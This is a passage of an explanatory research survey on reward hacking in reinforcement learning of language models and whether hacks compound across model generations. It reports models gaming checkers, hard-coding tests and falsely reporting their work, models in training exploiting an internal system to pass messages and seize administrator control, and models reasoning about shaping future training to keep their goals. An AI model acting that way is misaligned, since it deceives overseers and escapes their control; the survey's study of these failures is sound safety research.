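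| Rewarded word | Share of stories with it before training | Steps until half of stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

At the start, "Tuesday" would have appeared in about one story every five steps, with 128 stories per step. By step 100 it appeared in 47.7% of stories, and its share was still rising. This makes it hard to rely on a hack staying rare because it starts out rare, although a hidden reward for using one word is much easier to exploit than most loopholes.

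Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, worked with a more realistic loophole. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". To predict which of these would spread, the researchers multiplied three numbers:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

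where $N$ is the number of attempts per training step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the model writes the worthless answer, and FPR (the false positive rate) is how often the judge accepts it. The result is the expected number of times per step that the trick earns a reward. For example, one judge accepted the curly bracket on 63% of problems. With 256 attempts per step, a model that writes it 4% of the time has an exposure of about 6.5, while one that writes it 0.3% of the time has an exposure of about 0.5.

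To vary $\hat{p}$, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with worthless ones. In the main experiment, worthless answers took hold in 12 of 33 runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure. None with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. No hack took hold in the three control runs, which replaced none of the correct answers. As with o4-mini's clean traces, model-generated text did no visible harm when it contained no hacks.

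The main runs were heavily seeded, with worthless answers making up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. But hacks also took hold in all six runs where they made up only 3% to 3.8% of the data. Without seeding, they probably would not have taken hold in such short runs. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns, so exposure would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every match.

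Hacking grew only on hard problems, and the way GRPO calculates advantage helps explain why. In a group of eight attempts, a hack that passes gets an advantage of +2.65 if the seven honest attempts fail, but only +0.38 if six of them pass. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, an accepted hack received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Countdown-Code shows a similar pattern, with hacking rising sharply as honest performance levelled off or fell.

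Hacks can also spread on easy tasks. Prime Intellect asked for short texts that followed a list of writing rules, and secretly rewarded the word "silver". The hack spread quickly both when the rules were impossible to satisfy all at once and when they were trivial. In this setup, a response could follow the rules and contain the word, so the two rewards added up. Once every response scored the same on the rules, any difference in reward came from the secret word.

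*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode problems with planted loopholes, and measured how long hacks took to reach half of all attempts. Models that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. Models given more attempts per problem reached it sooner, probably because they were more likely to stumble on the hack. Ordering the problems from easy to hard also tended to speed this up, perhaps because it grouped the hard problems together, and few honest attempts at those could compete with hacks.

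### Why some hacks spread and others do not

Cheating grew in Countdown-Code, but in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, loose tests kept rewarding wrong programs without teaching the model to write more of them. Hacks had plenty of opportunity to grow during 400 steps of GRPO on 250 basic Python tasks, with five runs per set of tests and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that the difference lies in how many problems a hack works on. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a certain hack on every problem, the checker accepts it on a share $u$ of problems, and an average attempt passes with probability $V$. Where the checker accepts the hack, its reward is $1-V$ above average. Elsewhere, its reward is $V$ below average. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so these pushes combine:

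$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V = u-V.$$

A hack that works on 10% of problems therefore becomes less common once the model passes more than 10% of the time, while one that works on every problem keeps becoming more common until every attempt passes. Rewriting the checker works on every Countdown puzzle, but a wrong program that passes one task's loose tests usually fails on the next task.

Li and colleagues tested whether cheating grows under reinforcement learning, using a tiny model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5%. When all the problems shared the same wrong answer, it ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. At a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points,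 and with GRPO by 66. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, sharing a wrong answer made no difference.

This model has only about 100,000 parameters and two-digit answers, and Li and colleagues present their account of the earlier studies as a hypothesis. But their account fits other results. In one of the loopholes that Deng and colleagues studied, the model could see the example tests. Among early attempts that passed only those tests, faulty programs were fairly common and hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. Hard-coding the visible answers works on every problem, whereas a particular bug helps with only one.

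It may also help explain why EleutherAI researchers saw hacking grow very slowly, if at all, when they tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models. Their roughly 750 problems were spread over 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker, so no single trick worked on most of them. The researchers instead suspect that Qwen3 models don't readily generalise a tendency to hack. After fine-tuning on 13 of the exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B were equally good at finding new ones when asked to, succeeding about 35% of the time. Without being asked, GPT-OSS-20B exploited about 25% of cases, and Qwen3-32B fewer than 5%.

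A penalty for leaving the starting model, known as a KL penalty, limits this kind of growth. With such a penalty of strength $\beta$, ideal training would give an answer $y$ the probability

$$p(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_z p_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}},$$

where $p_0$ gives the starting model's probabilities, $r$ is the reward and the sum runs over all possible answers $z$. Two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. If a model starts with 40% correct answers and 2% hacks on a problem, and all of them pass, hacks can rise to at most 2 in 42, or 4.8%. Real training often uses a weak penalty or none, and can end up far from this ideal. The penalty can also preserve bad answers that training would otherwise remove. In the multiplication experiment with a different wrong answer for each problem, a strong penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. It may affect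 the reasoning too, since *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports models that hacked under a penalty while their traces described solving the problem.

### Removing the hacks or the reward for them

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that had reached 96%:

| Remedy | Hacking | Honest performance |
|---|---|---|
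| Mild warning in the prompt | Below 20% | Levelled off near 40% |
| Strict warning in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompt | Almost none once removed | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for hacks | Below 20% | Kept improving |
| Hacks removed before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78%, the best result |

The warnings quickly stopped the hacking but also seem to have stopped the model from learning the task. Prime Intellect found that a warning can also speed up hacking. When "silver" earned the secret reward, telling the one-billion-parameter model not to write about metals made hacking take off at step 41 instead of step 64, possibly because the warning made the model more likely to produce related words.

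The penalties were surprisingly effective for their size. With a penalty of 0.25, a hack still earned 0.75, compared with 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a failure. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so small differences in reward can have large effects. In a group of seven hacks and one honest solution, the honest solution gets +2.65 and each hack gets −0.38, the same as if the hacks had earned 0. If every honest attempt fails, the hacks still get a higher reward than the failures, so a mild penalty offers little protection on problems the model cannot yet solve.

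Larger penalties worked better, and their effect carried over to other tasks. As the penalty increased, hacking by the same model fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. To apply a penalty, a developer has to detect hacks throughout training. In Countdown-Code, comparing files is enough to detect them, because every hack edits something the model should have left alone. Removing hacks from the fine-tuning data requires a way to check for true correctness, but the check is needed only once. Khalifa and colleagues recommend cleaning the data where possible and using penalties otherwise.

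Cleaning the data would not have helped with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without any examples. For models like that, the developer has to fix the checker or change the training. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real runs, hacks reached half of all attempts 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones.

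When a developer cannot fix every flaw in a checker, the most urgent ones to fix are those a model can exploit on many problems. Li and colleagues trained a multiplication model with a checker that accepted two wrong answers per problem, one that was the same for every problem and one that varied. They then compared two repairs that removed equally many of the checker's errors. Removing the shared wrong answer left the model 8 percentage points more accurate after training than removing the varied ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. The checker's reward ended at 97% or higher with either repair, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed a problem.

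## Whether the effect builds up over successive models

The Countdown-Code experiment stopped after one teacher had taught one set of students. Shortcuts compound only if each round of training, or each model a developer releases, starts out more prone to them than the last. Research on model collapse, which people often cite as a reason to expect this, mostly concerns a different failure, but it shows how errors build up and what stops them.

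### How errors pile up

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and published their main results in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth round, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

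The simplest case is a model that only estimates an average. The first model averages $n$ real measurements, which vary around the true value with variance $\sigma^2$, so its expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n$. It then generates $n$ synthetic measurements around its own estimate, and the second model averages those. Each model adds new sampling error to the error it inherits, and nothing pulls the estimate back towards the truth. The expected squared error of model $t$ is therefore

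$$\frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The tenth model's error is ten times the first model's. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) finds the same steady growth in linear regression, where a model learns how much weight to give each of several input features. After $k$ rounds of synthetic data, the error is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2\phi}{1-\phi}+k\,\frac{\sigma_0^2\phi_0}{1-\phi_0},$$

where $\phi$ is the number of features divided by the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, and the subscript 0 marks the models that generate the synthetic data. The first term is the error a model would have with clean data. With 100 features, 1,000 examples and equal noise throughout, ten rounds make the error eleven times as large.

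If each model also estimates the variance of its data in the standard way, by maximum likelihood, the variance shrinks too. Each estimate is on average $1-1/n$ times the variance of the distribution the data came from, where $n$ is the number of measurements per round. With 100 measurements per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 37% of the original.

### Keeping the old data

These results assume that each round's synthetic data replaces everything that came before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined what happens if developers add synthetic data to the old data instead. In the example of the average, model $t$ now learns from one real batch and $t-1$ synthetic ones. The newest batch makes up only $1/t$ of the data, so it adds only $1/t^2$ as much squared error as it would alone:

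$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{t^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value, however long the chain. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit, and points out that a developer doesn't need to know which examples are real to benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate policy, in which the data is entirely synthetic but each dataset is larger than the last. For the average, the errors relative to the first model are:

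| Model in the chain | Replace old data | Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives faster decay under replacement. The decay grows with the square of the number of rounds because the derivation includes a factor for compounding between rounds. But the paper's practical advice is similar. It finds that keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes the result.

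*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this. In its linear model, the error includes a term proportional to $p^2c^2$, where $p$ is the synthetic share of the data and $c^2$ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce this term. Cutting the synthetic share from 10% to 1% reduces it a hundredfold but does not remove it.

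The two results are compatible because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only errors that grow without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* also counts errors that stop falling as the dataset grows. The second definition is more relevant to shortcuts. A dataset full of hacks is systematically wrong rather than noisy, so adding more data of the same kind won't average out the errors.

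Checking synthetic data before training on it moves successive models towards the answers the checker is most likely to accept. Suppose a model's estimate is off by 1, and the checker is most likely to accept answers that are off by 0.2. If each round of filtering and training moves the model halfway towards those answers, its error goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. The early rounds help a lot, but the error never falls below 0.2, and a model that started with an error of 0.1 would get worse. Verified data can therefore improve a model for several rounds before it mainly teaches the checker's mistakes, which include accepting hacks when the checker is a set of loose tests.

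### Losing variety is not the same as gaining a shortcut

If nothing favours hacks, sampling error will usually eliminate them. Suppose a dataset of 100 traces contains one hack, and each model in a chain trains on 100 traces from the one before, reproducing the mix with only sampling error. There is a 37% chance that the first model's traces contain no hacks, and then no later model can learn the hack from them. Because the expected share of hacks stays at 1% throughout, over a long enough chain they have a 99% chance of dying out and a 1% chance of taking over.

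Selection reverses those odds. If hacks pass the check twice as often as honest attempts, one hack leaves about two copies in the next dataset on average, and copies of it have roughly an 80% chance of persisting and spreading. In a dataset of realistic size, with thousands of hacks, the outcome depends almost entirely on selection.

The two failures also respond differently to the same remedies. Larger datasets slow model collapse, but they make rare hacks less likely to die out by chance. Keeping the old data limits how far copying errors can build up, but it only slows the spread of hacks. If the starting dataset has 1% hacks, and each round adds an equally large batch of filtered traces in which hacks have had the same twofold advantage, hacks make up about 5.5% of the accumulated data after ten rounds. They would make up 91% if each batch had replaced the last. The share in the accumulated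 data keeps rising, though it would take nearly 400 rounds to reach half, and a developer would probably change the tests long before then.

Collapse is also much easier to notice than reward hacking, because it makes outputs repetitive and lowers test scores, whereas a hack raises the score the developer is watching.

### Where a chain of learners ends up

Cognitive scientists studied a similar chain before anyone trained language models this way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from the previous person's speech and then teaches the next. Each learner starts with a prior, $\pi(h)$, which says how plausible each possible language $h$ is before they hear anything. After hearing some speech $d$, the learner adopts a language with the probability that Bayes's rule gives it, $p(h'\mid d)$. If teachers' languages are distributed according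 to the prior, so are their students':

$$\sum_h \pi(h)\sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h'\mid d)=\sum_d p(d)\,p(h'\mid d)=\pi(h').$$

Under mild conditions, every chain gradually settles into this distribution, whatever language the first teacher spoke. The distribution reflects what the learners were already inclined to believe.

The same calculation can describe a chain of models. Suppose a pretrained model has a 70% inclination to write general programs and a 30% inclination to special-case the tests. Each student sees one example from its teacher, and each habit produces a matching example 80% of the time. If the first teacher special-cases, its student has a 48% chance of writing general programs. The chance rises to 63% for the next student and 68% for the one after that, and then approaches 70%. If the inclinations were reversed, the chance of special-casing would approach 70%, even if the first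 teacher wrote general programs.

Learners who always adopt the most probable habit can exaggerate their inclinations. If each student has an 85% inclination towards general programs, a single example of special-casing would never outweigh it, so every student in the chain would write general programs. Seeing more examples makes each student copy its teacher more closely, which slows the drift towards that inclination.

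For language models, the prior is roughly what the model tends to do before it trains on the traces. STaR and ReST-EM restart each round from the same pretrained model, so the prior stays fixed. If nothing selects for hacks, successive models should drift back towards the pretrained model's habits, which would fit Africa and Mani's experiments, where hacks faded. The analogy is imprecise, because fine-tuning does not follow Bayes's rule and a test that hacks can pass also pushes the models towards hacking.

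A new model generation can differ from a new STaR round because its pretraining data may include text from its predecessors. Any habits in the machine-written traces of a corpus like K2-Horizon's then become part of the model that later fine-tuning starts from. If successive corpora contain more such text, drift is less constrained across a chain of released models than across STaR rounds, which all start from the same pretrained model.

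### Measured gains and losses over rounds

Repetition alone does not seem to increase hacking. In *FrogNano*, attempted hacks stayed rare and none succeeded, but hacking rose in GPT-3.5 Turbo over rounds that rewarded it. Neither experiment compared model-generated traces with human ones. Still, the results fit the idea that models start later rounds more prone to hacking only if earlier rounds rewarded hacks.

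Self-training can cause another kind of loss, even when the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* studied a setup in which a student model writes a trace and training pushes its token choices towards those of a teacher. The teacher is a copy of the model that also sees privileged information, such as a solution to the maths problem. Across five Qwen3 and OLMo models, this training lowered average accuracy on competition maths by up to 17% in relative terms. The drop grew with the amount of information only the teacher could see, and was largest when the student had room to write long traces.

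The damage was concentrated at points where several plausible continuations could lead to different lines of reasoning. A teacher that has seen the solution rarely needs to stop and reconsider, so it penalised the student for doing so. After training, the students checked their work, expressed doubt and returned to earlier steps less often, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Ordinary distillation from a teacher without the solution improved the same kind of model.

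STaR's hint step has a similar gap between what the writer of the trace knows and what the trained model will know. Repeating such training for several rounds might make the model steadily less likely to catch its own mistakes. That would make honest attempts fail more often and give hacks a larger advantage. The experiment does not measure change from round to round, so this is a conjecture.

### What one model passes to the next

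Forethought uses the term "direct inertia" for the unintended transfer of behaviour between models. One route is training a model on its predecessor's successful traces. The new model sees so much of its predecessor's writing that Forethought expects the two to be alike. Behaviour can also transfer without the developer's involvement, when people describe online how ChatGPT or Claude behaves and later models train on those descriptions. Forethought thinks post-training could greatly weaken this second route.

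Inertia of this kind would make each model resemble the last, preserving honesty or political impartiality as readily as a bad habit, so it gives no reason to expect models to get steadily worse. But it could make a bad habit slower to fix. Suppose a model hacks 10% of the time, its successor's training would by itself give a rate of 2%, and 80% of the difference between those rates carries over. The successor then hacks 8.4% of the time, and under the same conditions the rates for the next two models are 7.1% and 6.1%. The rate falls with every model but remains well above the 2% a developer might have expected immediately.

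The clearest public case of a habit growing from model to model is ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that OpenAI noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to favour outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs for the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times the rate in other responses.

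The habit spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs contained the words, the model used them more often, and some of its outputs went into supervised fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit further. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

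This closely resembles the loop in the compounding argument, with a harmless verbal tic in place of a hack. But it does not isolate the effect of the recycled text. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause of the tic, so the faulty reward may have affected the model directly. OpenAI has since removed that reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

OpenAI reports in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* that the model sometimes considered how its actions during reinforcement learning might shape the behaviour of future models. In some examples, it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, or asked for its output to be left out of training. In others, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

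Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe the same kind of reasoning in a Chinese model during ordinary evaluations that did not mention training. In their examples, the model seemed to protect goals that its developer would share, which could work against drift. But they warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep them. In that case, a falling hacking rate during training would be poor evidence that the underlying tendency to hack had weakened.

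### Hacking rates in released models

If shortcuts built up steadily from one model to the next, newer models should hack more on the same test. Comparing figures from different system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) is risky, because the tests change and sometimes contain errors. Anthropic (2025), for example, corrected its figures for impossible coding tasks more than three months after publishing the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

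Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, offers a better comparison. The company used the same judge model to grade reinforcement learning episodes from every model it had released since Opus 4.6. The judge looked for rewarded cheating, such as finding hidden tests or reference solutions and earning the reward with them. A separate classifier looked for false reports, in which the model's final account of its work contradicts what it did. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on another kind of test, made up of tasks with no honest solution. Each row below compares models on one test:

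| Test | Earlier models | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded cheating, coding environments | 0.12–0.44% (Opus 4.6 to Fable 5) | 0.06% (Mythos 5.1) |
| False reports, shared environments | 0.59% (Opus 4.6) | 0.18% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Impossible coding tasks | 45.0% (Opus 4.6) | 37.5% (Mythos Preview) |
| Impossible coding tasks, prompt against hacking | 37.5% (Opus 4.6) | 20.0% (Mythos Preview) |
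| Impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% (Opus 4.6) | 13.3% (Mythos Preview) |
| Impossible computer-use tasks, prompt against hacking | 31.6% (Opus 4.6) | 3.8% (Mythos Preview) |

Every row shows a fall. If rewarded cheating had started at 0.12% and doubled with each of three models, it would have reached about 1%. The falls are strong evidence against the idea that hacking must rise with each model, at least at Anthropic. They are weaker evidence against an underlying tendency to compound, because Anthropic intervenes in the loop.

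Each model trained on a different mix of environments, and the mix can affect the results more than the model does. In the card's figures for misuse of credentials, the classifier flagged no Mythos 5.1 episodes on a fixed set of older environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes over the model's full training mix, which included newer environments. Grading errors could also affect the results for rewarded cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge and may miss subtle tricks by a more capable model.

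Attempts to cheat are also far more common than successes. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shares with other recent models, the judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model. Most of these attempts evidently gained no reward through cheating, which should keep the loop from amplifying them. But if a model looks for hidden tests, finds none and then solves the task honestly, it can still get the full reward. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen the habit of looking for tests along with the honest solution, much as talk about tests spread through honest traces in the perfect-labels experiment. This may help explain why attempts remain common.

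Computer-use training shows how newer models can hack more than older ones without inheriting the behavior from them. Some of Anthropic's environments showed a login screen but gave the model no password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic had tested some of these environments with older, less capable models, which could not find the hacks that a newer model found. Mythos 5.1 hacked about 15% of the time on new computer-use tasks designed to measure the problem.

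An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or left an obvious opening for it. Anthropic temporarily removed them from future training runs and added environments that discourage hacking. If its next model hacks less, those changes will be the most likely reason, and the result will be weak evidence of what would have happened without them.

The record for GPT models looks less encouraging. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that the testing organisation METR had evaluated with the same software. This result only ranks models on one set of tasks, so it can't show whether hacking rose steadily from one GPT model to the next. Studies disagree on whether more capable models hack more. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor found that they generally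 do, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a test built from impossible coding tasks, showed the same pattern, except for Claude models. *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models.

Rogero also describes a case at OpenAI in which models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months to pass messages, and later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in July 2026, removed the models' access and fixed the flaws, but continued the training. Within days, the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. Patching the environment doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next stage of training starts with whatever the model learned from earlier rewards. The compounding argument predicts this worse starting point, but here it arose through reinforcement learning on the models' own actions, so human-written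 solutions in the earlier training data might not have prevented it.

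## Whether human-written reasoning is a safer source

Finding shortcuts in model-written traces establishes only part of the claim about drift. Establishing the rest requires evidence that human-written reasoning on the same problems would do less harm.

### Why human text might be safer

Someone explaining in a textbook how to find a median has no test answers to hard-code. The explanation may be clumsy or wrong, but nobody chose it because it fooled a developer's checker. It also comes from outside the loop of training on model-generated reasoning, so any hacks in it have not already multiplied over earlier rounds.

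This advantage comes from the lack of selection rather than from the author being human. Code that people submit to programming contests has usually been filtered too, because it had to pass the contest's tests before anyone collected it. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini's traces caused no drift after the researchers removed the hacks.

Some evidence favours human authors. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the model that imitated people reached right answers through faulty reasoning less often than the STaR model. For OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 poor human answers to maths questions and, separately, on 6,000 insecure functions from real codebases. The resulting models that stayed coherent gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. Deliberately incorrect synthetic data made the same model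 broadly misaligned and strongly activated an internal feature that the researchers call a "toxic persona", which the human data barely activated.

However, the people had made honest mistakes, while the synthetic answers were wrong on purpose, so either intent or authorship could explain the difference. This comparison also measured misalignment, not reward hacking. Some of the models trained on the human data became incoherent, even when the data was good. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human text, often almost imperceptibly, the models trained on it were less incoherent and less misaligned.

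### What written solutions leave out

People usually write up a solution after they have found it and leave out the false starts. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried to avoid this by asking former maths competitors to solve 50 problems and record their thinking in great detail. The team then revised the solutions three times, adding headings such as "But wait...", working through simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order in which someone might discover them.

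The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model without reasoning training, on each version. For comparison, they used traces for the same problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. They tested the results on 256 recent competition problems:

| Training examples | Average accuracy | Accuracy by majority vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (20 examples in the prompt) | 5.4% | 13.3% |
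| 50 human solutions, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| 50 human solutions, final version | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Final version, edited by a model | 7.8–10.0% | 15.6–18.0% |
| 50 QwQ traces with right answers | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| 50 QwQ traces with wrong answers | 21.2% | 33.6% |

Adding phrases like "but wait" to the human solutions did not help, and deleting them from the QwQ traces did little harm, so something other than the wording must explain the difference. Du and colleagues suggest that human write-ups don't show the order in which the solution was found, and that solutions by several people with different styles are harder to learn from than those of one consistent model. The mix of styles may matter more with only 50 examples than it would in a large dataset.

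*Mind the Gap* (2025) measures the effect of missing steps more directly. The researchers deleted steps from a set of maths solutions, and severe gaps reduced the accuracy of models trained on the solutions by up to 27.83%. They also trained a model to find and fill gaps in existing datasets. Filling the gaps in NuminaMath, a large collection of competition solutions, raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 43.9% to 49.7%. Adding steps in random places helped much less. It raised a smaller Qwen model's score by 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for filling the detected gaps.

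A model that learns from such solutions may learn to skip steps. That isn't reward hacking, but it could make reward hacking harder to detect, because a copied answer looks less suspicious in a trace that normally skips steps.

Human-written reasoning could also make hacking more rewarding if the model learns less from it. Suppose a hack always passes the check. It would pass about 5 times as often as honest attempts if those pass 19.3% of the time, as with the QwQ-trained model, and about 22 times as often if they pass 4.5% of the time, as with the model trained on the final human version. Human examples may contain fewer hacks, but any remaining hack would have a larger advantage if the model learned less from them. A better starting model or a larger dataset would narrow this gap, and nobody has measured the gap's effect on hacking.

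### Wrong machine traces against correct human ones

Du and colleagues' result with wrong answers is not a fluke of 50 examples. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared human and machine reasoning across several models and kinds of problem. For each training problem, they sampled 64 solutions from Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT and picked one with a right final answer and one with a wrong one, where both existed. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the human solutions, the right machine traces or the wrong ones. The table gives the best test accuracy that each model reached during training:

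| Test | Student model | Human solutions | Machine traces, wrong answers | Machine traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
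| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |

Training on the wrong traces worked better than training on the human solutions everywhere except on maths with the Qwen model, which already scored 53% on MATH and 69% on GSM8K before training. The human solutions helped the other models surprisingly little. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B did no better after training on them than with just four examples in the prompt.

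Some of the gaps are less reliable than they look. Llama's accuracy on MATH, averaged over training instead of taken at its best point, was 17% with human solutions and 15% with wrong traces. Gemma-2-27B-IT rarely failed on GSM8K, so the researchers had only 594 wrong traces. These came from problems the model sometimes got wrong, whereas the researchers drew the right traces at random, so the wrong traces probably covered harder problems.

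Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that machine traces are easier for the student to learn from because they are closer to what it would write anyway. Before training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) of 0.86 on the human solutions, 0.57 on the right machine traces and 0.58 on the wrong ones. The researchers also had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's best score on MATH from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, the 9B model's highest score with any dataset.

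The other explanation is that a trace with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. The researchers inspected ten traces with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six, while four of ten traces with right answers had faulty reasoning. They also asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for thoroughly flawed solutions, such as one that multiplied by the square root of 24 to work out how many lemons a recipe needs. As the share of these traces in the training data rose from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%, Gemma-2-2B's best score on MATH fell from 18% to 14%, 12% and 8%.

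The flawed traces were about as easy for the student to predict as the good ones, with a loss of 0.59, but it learned the least from them. So closeness to the student's own style helps only if the content is reasonably sound.

*Shape of Thought* measured accuracy, not hacking, but both explanations have implications for hacking. If models learn more easily from text that resembles their own, they may also learn a hack more easily from another model's trace than from a person's code, which would support the claim that model-generated reasoning speeds up drift. But if wrong traces are nearly as useful as right ones, a developer has less need for the final-answer filter that gives hacks their advantage. In the simple model, training on unfiltered traces sets $r$ to 1, so the share of hacks doesn't change, though reinforcement learning could still raise it later.

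Whether traces are correct can matter more on other tasks. The same researchers trained models on Countdown puzzles, for which they had no human solutions. Models trained on wrong traces reached best scores of 16–21%, compared with 34–38% for models trained on correct ones.

### Rewriting expert solutions in the student's style

Human experts can solve problems that models can't, so developers have a reason to use their solutions even if models learn poorly from them. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, developed a method called DAIL that rewrites a solution in the student's own style. They tested it on 417 solutions to AIME problems and 669 olympiad proofs. For models that already reason at length, the rewriting works one token at a time:

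1. The student, which sees only the problem, proposes the next token.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, which also sees the expert's solution, checks the proposal.
3. If the copy gives the token at least a set probability, the token stays. Otherwise the copy supplies one.

The rewritten solution follows the expert's method but fills in steps the expert skipped. For example, one geometry solution used the fact that an angle was acute without proving it, and the rewritten version added the proof.

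Rewriting also introduces shortcuts. Because the rewriting model is given the result in advance, it sometimes forces a derivation to reach it. In one example, the model derived an expression with an irrational part and ignored that part to get the known answer. STaR's hint step carries the same risk, although in rewriting the known result comes from a human solution.

To discourage this, Mendes and colleagues use a second frozen copy that sees only the expert's key intermediate results. It tends to jump from one result to the next, which makes it a useful bad example. At each token, training minimises

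$$D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{full solution})-\gamma\,D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{results only}),$$

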